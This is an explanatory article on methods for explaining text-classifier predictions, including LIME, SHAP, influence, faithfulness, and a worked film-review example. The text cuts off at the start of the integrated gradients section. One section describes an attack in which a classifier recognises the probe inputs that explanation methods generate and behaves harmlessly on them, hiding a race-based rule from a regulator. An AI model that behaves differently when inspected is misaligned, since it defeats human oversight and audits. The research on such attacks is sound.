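# Input-based, example-based, rule-based and adversarial explanations of classifier predictions

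## Four ways to explain a classifier's prediction

A classifier is a model that assigns an input, such as a text, to one of a fixed set of classes. It might classify an email as "spam" or "not spam", or a film review as "positive" or "negative". An explanation of a prediction is the reason the model assigned a particular input to a particular class. Developers usually train a classifier by collecting inputs to which people have already attached the right class (the label), then running an automatic procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. A person can read the numbers in a simple classifier, but a modern neural network has millions or billions of them, and reading them doesn't show why it classified a given review as positive. The field that tries to explain predictions is called explainable AI or interpretability, and many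 authors use the two terms interchangeably.

*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of methods for natural language processing (NLP), separates research on what a model has encoded from research on why it makes certain predictions. A translation model may encode information about a sentence's grammar without using it to translate, so finding that information in the model does not explain the translation. Explaining a prediction means making a causal claim, for example that certain words or training examples led the model to its output.

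Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of correct predictions it makes on test data, which are labelled inputs kept out of training. But test data mostly come from the same collection as the training data and have the same quirks, so a classifier that exploits a quirk scores well on both, and its accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. Lyu and colleagues write that "solving the dataset does not mean learning the task". Their example is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). Models do decently on collections for this task when they receive only the hypothesis, although nobody can tell what follows from a premise without reading it.

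### An example classifier

A film-review classifier with a handful of weights is enough to show the problem. It computes the score

z = 0.2 + 2.0·great − 2.5·dull + 1.5·Spielberg − 3.0·(not and great)

where each word counts 1 if it is present in the review and 0 if it is absent, and the last term counts only if "not" and "great" are both present. The prediction is positive when z is above 0. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the score into a probability that the review is positive.

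| Review | Terms that count | z | p | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Great film" | 0.2 + 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.90 | positive |
| "Not great" | 0.2 + 2.0 − 3.0 | −0.8 | 0.31 | negative |
| "Dull Spielberg film" | 0.2 − 2.5 + 1.5 | −0.8 | 0.31 | negative |
| "Spielberg film, not great" | 0.2 + 2.0 + 1.5 − 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.67 | positive |

Only the last prediction is wrong. The classifier does account for "not". Together, "not" and "great" lower the score by 1.0, and without the director's name the review would be classified as negative. The name adds 1.5, which makes the prediction positive. A weight like that arises when most of the training reviews that mention Spielberg are favourable, but his reputation isn't evidence that this reviewer liked this film.

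Suppose 40 of 1,000 test reviews mention Spielberg, and two of those 40 call his film "not great". The fault causes two errors, which lower accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, too little for anyone to go looking for the cause.

Sentiment classifiers for real reviews have the same problem. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) describes one in which four words are strongly associated with the positive class. Two of them, "enjoyable" and "masterpiece", are reasons to think a review favourable, but "animated" and "spielberg" are not. In the same paper, "seagal", the name of an actor known mostly for martial-arts films, has a larger weight than "failure". *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) describes a classifier that labelled "Really good movie" as negative, because "movie" went with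 low ratings in its training data ("film" went with high ones) and the weight on "good" was too small to make up for it. Classifiers that don't just add up word weights can have the problem too. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) analyses RoBERTa, a neural language model, and finds that "Spielberg" lies close to the words that make film reviews genuinely positive.

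### Kinds of bug

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, call such a fault a bug. They note that some machine learning researchers use the word for programming errors, and others for test errors that are especially damaging or hard to explain. They adopt the definition of Adebayo and colleagues, in which a model bug is contamination in the learning or prediction pipeline that makes the model produce wrong predictions or learn error-causing associations. By this definition, a model that has learned such an association because of contamination has a bug even if it has not yet made a visible mistake.

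The Spielberg weight is a shortcut, also called a spurious correlation or artefact, which is a signal that correlates with the label in the training data but is not a reason for it. Identifying a shortcut requires a judgement about the task that no statistic supplies. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* tests a word by asking whether one would expect it, all else being equal, to be a determining factor in the label, as one would for "masterpiece" but not for "Spielberg".

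Wrong labels cause bugs more directly. In a 2017 experiment that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni describe, Koh and Liang flipped the labels of a random 10 per cent of their training data to test whether explanations would help an inspector find the wrong ones. Too little training data can also cause bugs, because the classifier may learn patterns that occur by chance. If only five training reviews contain the word "Tuesday" and all five happen to be favourable, training is likely to give "Tuesday" a positive weight. A classifier can also fit its training data well but fail on inputs unlike that data, for instance when it is trained on reviews of one type of product and then used on reviews of another.

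These kinds overlap. Small training sets lead to shortcuts, and a shortcut often does no harm until the classifier receives inputs in which the signal it relies on no longer matches the label.

### The four families

Explanations can reveal such faults when accuracy does not. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni survey 15 studies of explanation-based debugging, in which people inspect explanations of a model and give feedback that developers use to repair it. They name four formats for the explanations.

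An input-based explanation identifies which parts of the input were important for the prediction, usually by scoring each word or highlighting parts of the text. It is also called feature attribution, feature importance or saliency. For "Spielberg film, not great", it identifies "Spielberg", the word that keeps the classifier's score above zero.

An example-based explanation consists of the training examples that are most similar to the input or that most influenced the prediction. Influence is the estimated change in a prediction, or in its loss (a measure of how wrong the prediction is), if one training example were removed or given more weight. A reader who wants to know where the model learned its behaviour needs this kind of explanation. In the film example, it will include favourable training reviews that mention Spielberg.

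Rule-based explanations are if-then conditions on the input that approximate how the model decides. A reader can use them to tell when to expect the same prediction again. Here the rule might be "if the review contains 'Spielberg', the prediction is positive". For this classifier, the rule holds for every review that doesn't contain the word "dull".

An adversarial explanation is the smallest change to an input that changes the prediction, and it is used to reveal misbehaviour. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, say it answers the question of what would break the model's prediction. Replacing "Spielberg" with the name of a director whose name has no weight in the model lowers the score to −0.8, so the prediction turns negative although the reviewer's opinion of the film has not changed.

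### Local and global, post-hoc and self-explaining

Most of these explanations are local, meaning they concern one prediction. A global explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. The film classifier's formula is a complete global explanation, since anyone can use it to work out what the model will do with any review, but nothing so short exists for a large network. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that most debugging studies use local explanations partly because a comprehensible global explanation of a complex model has to leave out so much that it misses some bugs. They cite FIND, an earlier debugging system from Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues that displays only global explanations. It worked better on gender bias in a detector of abusive language than on the less obvious mismatch between product types in review data. With local explanations, somebody has to decide which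 are worth reading and read them one by one. An option in between is to explain a group of predictions together, such as all the false positives of one class, but the survey found no debugging study that had tried this.

Explanations also differ in when they are produced. A self-explaining model produces its explanation as it makes a prediction. Decision trees and logistic regression are self-explaining, and so is the film classifier, which is a logistic regression with an extra term for one pair of words. For other models, a separate procedure must compute a post-hoc explanation after training. Some of these procedures need access to the model's parameters. Others only alter the input and record how the output changes, so they can be used even when the model's owner keeps its parameters secret.

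*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) advises against placing more trust in self-explaining models without evidence. It argues that the claim that a model is inherently interpretable has to be verified. Its example is attention, a mechanism in many language models that assigns weights to the input words as part of the computation. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on whether they reflect what drives the prediction.

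### Faithfulness and plausibility

The attention experiments raised doubts about faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish it from plausibility, the degree to which an explanation convinces people. An explanation can easily have one without the other. If an explanation of the film classifier's error highlighted only "great", readers would probably accept it, assuming that the classifier had overlooked the "not". But the formula has a term for the combination of "not" and "great", and it more than cancels the weight of "great". A developer who believed the highlight would try to fix the handling of negation, which works in this sentence, and leave the Spielberg weight unchanged.

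Lyu and colleagues describe two extremes. A printout of every weight in a model is perfectly faithful but convinces no one. Asking people which words they would have relied on, and presenting their answers as the explanation, gives a perfectly plausible result that has nothing to do with the model. Lyu and colleagues also point out that an odd explanation is difficult to use for debugging, because it doesn't show whether the fault lies in the model or in the explanation. When a sentiment classifier's explanation highlights "the" and "a" instead of "awesome", the model may depend on those words because of a shortcut in the data, or the explanation may be wrong about the model.

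The harm is greatest when an explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They conclude that people's opinions of an explanation cannot test its faithfulness, because anyone able to assess that would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not prove faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better with this system because the nicer-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, even though every highlight would be unfaithful.

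So researchers test faithfulness indirectly, and Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind these tests. Some tests rely on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models with the same predictions. Lyu and colleagues reject this assumption, and they have a strong counter-example in sorting algorithms, which all return the same list but reach it in quite different ways. Other tests rely on the assumption that a model's decisions on similar inputs are similar if and only if its reasoning is similar. Tests of word scores commonly rely on a third assumption, that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another. Even the film classifier violates this one. "Not" has no effect on its own but an effect of −3.0 next to "great", so no single number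 can express what "not" contributes in general.

An explanation simpler than the model cannot match it on every input, so Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the same graded view for verbal accounts of a model's internal workings.

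### Rival classifications

The division into four is a convention, which Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni signal by introducing it with "for instance". Other surveys divide the field differently. Madsen and colleagues also sort by what an explanation communicates, but use ten categories, in rough order from concrete to abstract. They also classify two standard methods differently. They put anchors, a method whose output is an if-then condition, under input features rather than rules, presumably because the condition consists of words from the input. They put a method that produces general adversarial replacement rules under rules rather than adversarial examples.

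*Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) classes adversarial examples as example-based explanations, along with the influence of training data and counterfactuals (altered inputs that show what would have led to a different outcome). All three explain the model through whole instances. The review with another director's name and the old training reviews that mention Spielberg would then belong to one family, although a developer would use them very differently. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) divides explanations into feature attribution, example-based and function-based. The last category covers any explanation that can itself produce a prediction, so it includes both a simple linear model fitted around one input and a set of if-else rules, even if the reader only sees the linear model as a list of word scores.

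Lyu and colleagues group explanation methods into five families, mainly by how they work. They complain that many classifications mix up different properties. For example, some list "example-based", "local" and "global" as alternatives, although an explanation can be both example-based and local.

The harshest critic is Søgaard (2021), who reviewed ten taxonomies in *Shortcomings of Interpretability Taxonomies for Deep Neural Networks* and judged each one redundant, incomplete or inconsistent. Of the six methods that appeared in more than one taxonomy, four were classified differently. He objects to the term "post-hoc" because it means "after the prediction" for a local method and "after training" for a global one. His objection most relevant to the four families is that the form of an explanation is independent of the method behind it, since the same method can yield word scores, summary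 statistics or a picture.

He instead proposes two distinctions. The first is between local and global methods, and the second is between methods that only run the model forwards, from input to output, and methods that also send a signal backwards through it. He calls a method global if it includes a step that fits new parameters to data. This definition is tidy, but it conflicts with how he classifies LIME, a well-known method that gets its word scores by fitting a small linear model to altered copies of one input. He counts LIME as local, though a strict reading of his definition would make it global.

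Søgaard is right that grouping explanations into these four families shows little about how they are computed. Two input-based methods may share only the coloured words on the screen, and one can fail where the other does not. The split groups explanations by what the reader is shown, which matters a lot in debugging because what people see largely determines how they can respond. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni make this point about feedback. People who see word scores can mark the words that shouldn't count, and people who see training examples can correct the labels.

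The four types do not include free-text explanations, in which a model generates a sentence to justify its prediction or writes out its reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes recent research as moving away from highlights and towards these forms. Free-text explanations are easy to read but hard to check. A tester can delete a highlighted word from the input and see whether the prediction changes, but can't do this with a generated sentence because it was never in the input. One common test inserts a word instead. If adding "Spielberg" to a lukewarm review flips the prediction, a faithful explanation should mention Spielberg. Critics cited by Sun argue that even this test shows only that a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not whether the same computation produced the answer and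 the explanation.

The four families also leave out the study of a model's internal parts. Zhao and colleagues review methods that train a small classifier on a network's internal states to find out what information they hold, and others that describe single neurons. In one project, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a short description of what activates each neuron in the older GPT-2 XL, and scored each description by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activity from it. More than 1,000 neurons received descriptions with high scores. Such work mostly concerns what a model has encoded, and a description of a neuron does not yet explain why the model labeled a particular review positive. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that, to explain this, researchers have to derive predictions that could prove wrong from the description and compare them with what the model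 does when they intervene on it.

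## Word scores by deletion: LIME and the newsgroup classifier

The simplest way to score a word is to delete it and see how much the classifier's output drops. The film classifier's output for "Spielberg film, not great" is 0.7. Without "Spielberg" the output is −0.8, so the name scores +1.5. Deleting "film" changes nothing, so it scores 0. Without "not" the output rises to 3.7, so "not" scores −3.0. Without "great" it rises to 1.7, so "great" scores −1.0.

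The word scores add up to −2.5, although the review scores 0.5 more than an empty text (0.7 against 0.2). The penalty of 3.0 for "not" and "great" together disappears when either word is deleted, so one-word deletion counts it twice. The methods LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP handle such combinations by deleting several words at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* and used it to find a fault in a text classifier that was right 94 per cent of the time.

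### What LIME found in the newsgroup classifier

The classifier was a support vector machine, a model that learns a boundary between two classes. Here the classes were messages from an online discussion group on atheism and messages from one on Christianity. Both sets came from 20 Newsgroups, a collection that researchers often use to compare text classifiers. The classifier correctly labelled 94 per cent of the messages kept out of training.

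LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have no connection with atheism or Christianity. Ribeiro and colleagues found "Posting" in 22 per cent of the training messages, 99 per cent of them from the atheism group. According to the 2016 blog post *LIME*, the test messages have the same pattern, with "Posting" appearing in almost 20 per cent of them but only twice in the Christianity group.

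The blog post also explains a prediction by a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) with 92.4 per cent accuracy on the same task. The forest correctly classified one message as being about atheism, with a probability of 0.57. LIME attributed 0.14 of this to "Host" and 0.12 to "NNTP", another header word. If those numbers are correct, deleting both words should lower the probability to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the post reports a result close to that.

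Boyd-Graber's lecture slides *Interpretability*, adapted from Ribeiro's, include a message with the subject line "Christianity is the answer" that calls Christianity the one true religion but contains two terms that occur almost only in atheism messages. A classifier that relies on those terms can assign the message to the wrong group despite its pro-Christian content.

Deleting the headers doesn't solve the problem, because the support vector machine then uses the names of frequent posters. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni add that some punctuation marks are more common in one group because of its members' writing habits. They also note that five of the 15 debugging studies in their survey use this collection. Much of the evidence that explanations help people repair text classifiers therefore comes from data with unusually obvious artefacts.

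Ribeiro and colleagues gathered 819 web pages about each belief to estimate how the classifier would do outside the collection. They compared the original classifier with a second one, for which they had removed many of the misleading words by hand.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup test messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Hand-cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

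Guessing would be right on half of the web pages, so the original classifier had learned little about religion. A developer who relied on test accuracy would still choose it over the better classifier.

### Repair by crowd workers

Ribeiro and colleagues then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to repair the original classifier. The workers had no training in machine learning. Each saw ten messages, with up to ten important words for each, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. None of them knew that the web pages existed.

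Ten workers took part in the first round. The researchers removed the words each worker had marked and retrained, producing ten classifiers. In each later round, five workers inspected each existing classifier, which produced 50 classifiers in the second round and 250 in the third. Average accuracy on the web pages rose each round, though the paper shows the gains only in a plot. Workers spent an average of 3.6 minutes per round, so the three rounds leading to each final classifier took just under eleven minutes of work.

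Ribeiro and colleagues chose the messages workers saw either at random or with a procedure called submodular pick. Submodular pick first gives every word an importance based on its LIME scores across all messages. It then adds messages one at a time, always taking the one whose explanation covers the most importance not yet covered. It skips a second message that only shows "Posting" again, because that message adds nothing. Workers removed 200 words per line with submodular pick and 157 with random selection, and submodular pick led to more accurate classifiers. The workers also largely agreed on which words to remove. At least half of them chose 174 of the 200 words, and all of them chose 68.

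The experiment has no group that removed words without seeing explanations, for instance by working from a list of frequent words. Such a group might have achieved some of the same gain, since people who see "Host" in a list can tell without LIME that it is irrelevant to religion. Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study by Groce and colleagues, whose participants looked at many mistakes of a classifier trained on 20 Newsgroups and still didn't notice the serious problems in the data. This suggests that people need help finding the suspicious words, though not necessarily from LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues also turned the task into a public demonstration, in which users click on words to remove them and a leader board ranks the retrained classifiers.

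They tested the same idea on an image classifier that they had deliberately made faulty. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to detect snow instead. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the other two mistook a husky on snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students then saw the same pictures with LIME's highlights, which marked the image regions behind each prediction.

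| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible cause | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The same students answered both times, so seeing the pictures a second time may account for part of the change. Still, 12 students suspected the snow before seeing an explanation, and all but two mentioned it afterwards.

### How LIME computes its scores

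LIME starts from the text whose prediction needs explaining. It represents the text as a list with a 1 for each distinct word, and makes altered copies by changing some of the 1s to 0s. For each copy, it randomly chooses how many words to keep, and then which ones. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of the class in question. Finally, it fits a linear model to these probabilities, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The model's inputs are the presence or absence of each word, and its coefficients are the word scores.

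Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as a minimisation:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here f is the classifier, x the original text, z an altered copy and z′ that copy written as a list of ones and zeros. G is the set of linear models, and the explanation ξ(x) is the model g in G that minimizes L + Ω(g). L adds up the squared differences between the outputs of the classifier and the linear model, each multiplied by the copy's weight π(z). That weight, the kernel, shrinks as the copy's distance D from x grows, and the width σ determines how quickly. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use cosine distance. Ω(g) is infinite for any model with more than K words, which keeps the explanation short. Finding the best K words exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with the lasso, a form of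 regression that pushes many coefficients to zero, and then refits the model on those words alone.

The procedure does not depend on the size of the training data or the classifier's internal workings. With 5,000 copies, explaining a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one from an image network took about ten minutes.

To test faithfulness, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees simple enough to read on book and DVD reviews, so that no prediction depended on more than ten words. LIME recovered over 90 per cent of those words on average. A method that deleted one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing a single word often left the prediction unchanged. But a classifier with ten relevant words is an easy case. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no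 faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, and that the chosen vocabulary can't express some behaviour. For instance, hiding patches of an image can't explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned images "retro".

### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's kernel and kernel width are judgement calls. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) instead looked for scores that follow from stated requirements. They found them in game theory, in Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method for dividing a group's earnings among its members. In a text, the words are the members and the classifier's score is the earnings.

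Suppose the words enter an empty text one at a time, and each receives the change in score that its arrival causes. The result depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all orders:

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ F∖{i} of [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all words in the text, and S is a set of words already present when word i is added. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in S come before i. The second bracket is the change that adding i causes.

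In the film review, "great" adds 2.0 if it comes before "not" in the order. If it comes after, it also triggers the 3.0 penalty, for a net change of −1.0. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the Shapley value of "great" is +0.5. "Not" adds nothing if it comes before "great" and −3.0 if it comes after, which averages to −1.5. "Spielberg" adds 1.5 in every order. The values sum to 1.5 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0.5, the difference between the review's score and that of an empty text.

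Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy, meaning that the scores and the baseline add up to the model's output. Their second requirement is that missing features get a score of zero. The third, consistency, is that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context. They prove that among all explanations that add up feature scores, only Shapley values meet all three requirements. LIME with its usual settings must therefore violate local accuracy or consistency.

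The SHAP paper also compared its values with people's intuitions. In one task, a sickness score was 5 for either fever or cough alone but only 2 for both together, and 30 people divided the 2 between the symptoms. The symptoms interact like the words in "not great", since each adds 5 on its own but takes away 3 if the other is present. The Shapley value is 1 for each symptom, whereas deleting one at a time gives −3 for each. People's answers agreed far better with SHAP than with LIME or a third method. This shows that Shapley values are a plausible way to share out credit, but not that they would help anyone understand an unfamiliar model, because the participants already knew how the score worked.

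Exact calculation is out of reach for most texts. The formula needs the model's output for every subset of the words, and each additional word doubles the number of subsets. Four words have 16 subsets, 20 words have over a million, and 60 have about 10¹⁸. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is Lundberg and Lee's name for these values and covers several ways of estimating them. An older method samples some of the orders. Their own general method, Kernel SHAP, keeps LIME's linear regression but drops Ω and replaces the kernel with

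π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where M is the number of words, k the number still present and C(M, k) the number of ways to choose k words from M. For a four-word review, the weight is 1/4 for copies with one word or three words left, and 1/8 for copies with two. A copy that has lost almost everything counts as much as one that has lost a single word, which is quite unlike LIME's preference for close copies. The complete text and the empty one have infinite weight, and this forces the scores to add up. Regression on a sample of the copies then approximates the Shapley values with fewer runs of the model than sampling the orders.

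SHAP also needs a definition of "missing". Lundberg and Lee use the average prediction given the features that are present, so the baseline is an average input rather than an empty one. If 4 per cent of reviews mention Spielberg and words occur independently, the name gets a score of 1.5 × (1 − 0.04) = 1.44. "Dull" gets a small positive score although the review doesn't contain it, because its absence raises the prediction relative to the average review.

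### How a setting changes the sign of "great"

The film review is short enough to run LIME on all 16 copies without sampling. If distance is the Euclidean distance between the lists of ones and zeros, each deleted word multiplies a copy's weight by the same factor r, which is close to 1 for a wide kernel and close to 0 for a narrow one. When LIME fits the score z, it gives "great" a coefficient of 2.0 − 3.0/(1 + r) and "not" a coefficient of −3.0/(1 + r).

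| Word | One-word deletion | Shapley value | LIME, r = 1 | LIME, r = 0.5 | LIME, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielberg | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| film | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not | −3.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −2.7 |
| great | −1.0 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.7 |

If all copies have the same weight (r = 1), LIME gives the Shapley values, because the classifier only combines words in pairs. With a term for three words, the two methods would differ. As the kernel narrows, LIME's scores approach those of one-word deletion. "Great" counts in favour of the positive prediction when the weights are equal, but against it when the kernel is very narrow. If each deletion halves a copy's weight, "great" drops out of the explanation.

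Every number in the table correctly describes the classifier. On average across all contexts, "great" raises the score, but in this review it lowers the score because "not" is present. A reader who sees only a green or red word doesn't know whether the colour shows the average effect or the effect in this review. The Spielberg fault doesn't have this ambiguity because the name's effect doesn't depend on the other words.

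LIME usually explains the probability rather than the score. With equal weights, "great" then gets only +0.02. The formula that converts scores into probabilities flattens out at the top, so adding "great" to an already positive text raises the probability only a little. The linear model is also inaccurate on the review it is supposed to explain. When fitted to the score with equal weights, it predicts 1.45 for the complete text, while the classifier gives 0.7.

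### Unnatural texts and unstable scores

Randomly deleting words produces texts that nobody would write. The Python library eli5 includes a version of LIME, and its tutorial *TextExplainer* uses a message about kidney stones that a newsgroup classifier assigns to medicine with a probability of 0.995. One of the 5,000 altered copies begins "As my kidney, isn' any can". The classifier's training data contained nothing like this, and its output on such fragments may have little to do with how it classifies real messages.

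Deleting six of the words, including "kidney", "medication" and "pain", lowered the probability of medicine to 0.376, which supported the explanation. The linear model also agreed with the classifier on nearly 99 per cent of fresh copies, weighted by their closeness to the original text. But the eli5 tutorial also includes cases in which LIME fails. One artificial classifier chose its class by whether the text had an odd number of characters or contained "medication". LIME identified the word but not the odd length, and agreement fell to 79 per cent, a sign that the explanation was unreliable.

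In another case, the agreement score gave a much weaker warning. The classifier used sequences of four or five characters, but LIME explained its prediction in whole words. The highlighted words still looked reasonable, and agreement was 92 per cent. Deleting single characters would suit such a classifier better, but even 50,000 copies gave noisy scores, and explaining one message took longer than training the classifier. When the tutorial limited deletions to three characters per copy, agreement rose to 99.9 per cent because the classifier still assigned almost every copy to medicine. The linear model had learned next to nothing about the probabilities. High agreement can therefore mean that the copies were too alike to reveal a difference.

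Sampling is another source of error, because two runs of LIME on the same long text use different copies and can give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to this because of the weighting. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disagrees, arguing that fitting LIME involves several sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Lundberg and Lee measured the spread by repeating each estimate 200 times at every sample size, for one decision tree that used all ten of its features and another that used three of 100. They found that LIME's values could differ considerably from the Shapley values. More samples make LIME's scores more stable, but the kernel determines the values they converge to.

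### Models built to fool LIME and SHAP

If altered inputs are easy to recognise, a dishonest developer can build a model that behaves well only on them. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagined a company that wants to use a discriminatory classifier and has to let a regulator query it. The company combines two classifiers:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

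The biased classifier f makes all the real decisions, while the harmless ψ classifies the inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. To tell the two kinds of input apart, Slack and colleagues altered real records the way each method does and trained a random forest to recognise the altered ones.

They tried this on three datasets about people, including COMPAS, which covers 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. There, f predicted reoffending from race alone, and ψ used a made-up feature unrelated to race. LIME ranked the made-up feature first for every held-out defendant. SHAP was harder to fool. Race lost first place in 84 per cent of cases, or 67 per cent when ψ used two made-up features. To fool SHAP, the company also had to give up some of f's decisions. The version built against LIME made the same decisions as f for every held-out defendant, but the one built against SHAP did so for only 91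 per cent.

Slack and colleagues didn't test their attack on text, though fragments like the one about kidney stones are presumably no harder to recognise than altered records. A film classifier of this kind would add 1.5 for "Spielberg" in complete reviews and nothing in fragments, so LIME would give the name a score near zero. The attack works because LIME's scores describe the model's behaviour on altered inputs. A developer debugging their own model has no reason to build such a classifier, but an ordinary model can also behave differently on altered inputs by accident.

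Changing LIME's kernel width didn't stop the attack. The attack did fail when the random forest could not distinguish altered inputs from real ones, which suggests replacing words with plausible alternatives instead of deleting them. SHAP's definition works this way, averaging over the inputs likely to occur given the features that are present. The usual shortcut produces unrealistic combinations because it treats features as independent. Under the strict definition, however, a word the classifier gives no weight, such as "film", gets part of the credit if it often occurs with "Spielberg". *SHLIME* (2025) is a more recent attempt to foil the attack, and uses Slack and colleagues' COMPAS results as its reference.

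### Language models behind an interface

Deletion needs only the model's outputs, so it seems ideal for commercial language models that outsiders can reach only through an interface. Gradient methods cannot be used there because they need the model's parameters. If such a model is used as a classifier and returns only a label, deleting one word at a time still works but gives coarser results. For the film review, deleting "Spielberg" changes the label to negative, and deleting any other word leaves it positive. Only "Spielberg" then gets a score, which in this case explains the label more clearly than decimal scores do.

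Deletion is harder to use when the model writes text, because there is no single probability to track and every altered prompt requires a whole new answer. Even with sentences as the units, a ten-sentence prompt has 1,024 subsets. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, consider the computation such methods require prohibitive for generated text and train a substitute for the language model instead.

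Rezaee and colleagues first collect prompts and the model's responses to them. They train a second network, the surrogate, to give a low value to genuine pairs of prompt and response and a higher one to mismatched pairs, including pairs of fragments. They then train a small third network to select the prompt sentences that account for a given part of the response. Training rewards this network when the selected sentences fit that part well and the remaining ones fit it badly, and a penalty keeps the selection short. The trained network explains a response in one pass, without querying the language model again. They tested the method on three models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, treating them as closed, and describe its selections as competitive in quality.

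The method reduces the number of queries but doesn't provide causal evidence. The surrogate learns which sentences tend to go with which responses, and a prompt sentence can fit a response without having influenced it. Rezaee and colleagues describe their approach as observational, not causal. They also found that prompts with sentences removed can differ from the data the surrogate was trained on. To address this, they offer an optional step of occasionally sending the shortened prompts to the language model and retraining the surrogate on its answers, which requires some of the queries the method was meant to avoid.

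## Word scores from gradients: question-answering models that ignored most of the question

LIME runs the classifier on thousands of altered texts to explain one prediction. A developer who has the model's parameters can use gradients instead. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. Training a neural network also requires gradients, so the standard software computes them quickly. In 2018, researchers used a gradient method to show that three question-answering models ignored most of the words in the questions.

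### Where the plain gradient misleads

In a linear model, each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value shows what that feature adds to the score. For a network, the gradient takes the place of the coefficient. To get gradients for the film classifier, treat each word as a number that can take any value from 0 to 1, and "not and great" as the product of two such numbers. Then

∂z/∂great = 2.0 − 3.0·not

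∂z/∂not = −3.0·great

∂z/∂Spielberg = 1.5

In "Spielberg film, not great" all three words have the value 1, so the gradient is −1.0 for "great", −3.0 for "not" and +1.5 for "Spielberg". One-word deletion gives the same scores, because z changes linearly when only one word changes. The gradient therefore counts the penalty for "not great" twice, as deletion does.

Networks have a further problem, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with a tiny network:

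f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a common building block of networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no credit even though the output depends only on x.

The film classifier's probability flattens out in a similar way. "Great Spielberg film" has a score of 3.7 and a probability of 0.976, which is 0.426 higher than for an empty text. But the gradients of the probability are only 0.047 for "great" and 0.035 for "Spielberg". As the classifier becomes more certain, its gradients account for less of the difference in probability. Here both words' gradients shrink by the same factor, so the words keep their order. In a large network, the gradients for some inputs can shrink more than others, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that plain gradients highlighted irrelevant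 parts of photographs.

### Integrated gradients

Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from an uninformative input called the baseline, moves in a straight line to the real input, and adds up the gradients on the way. The score of feature i is

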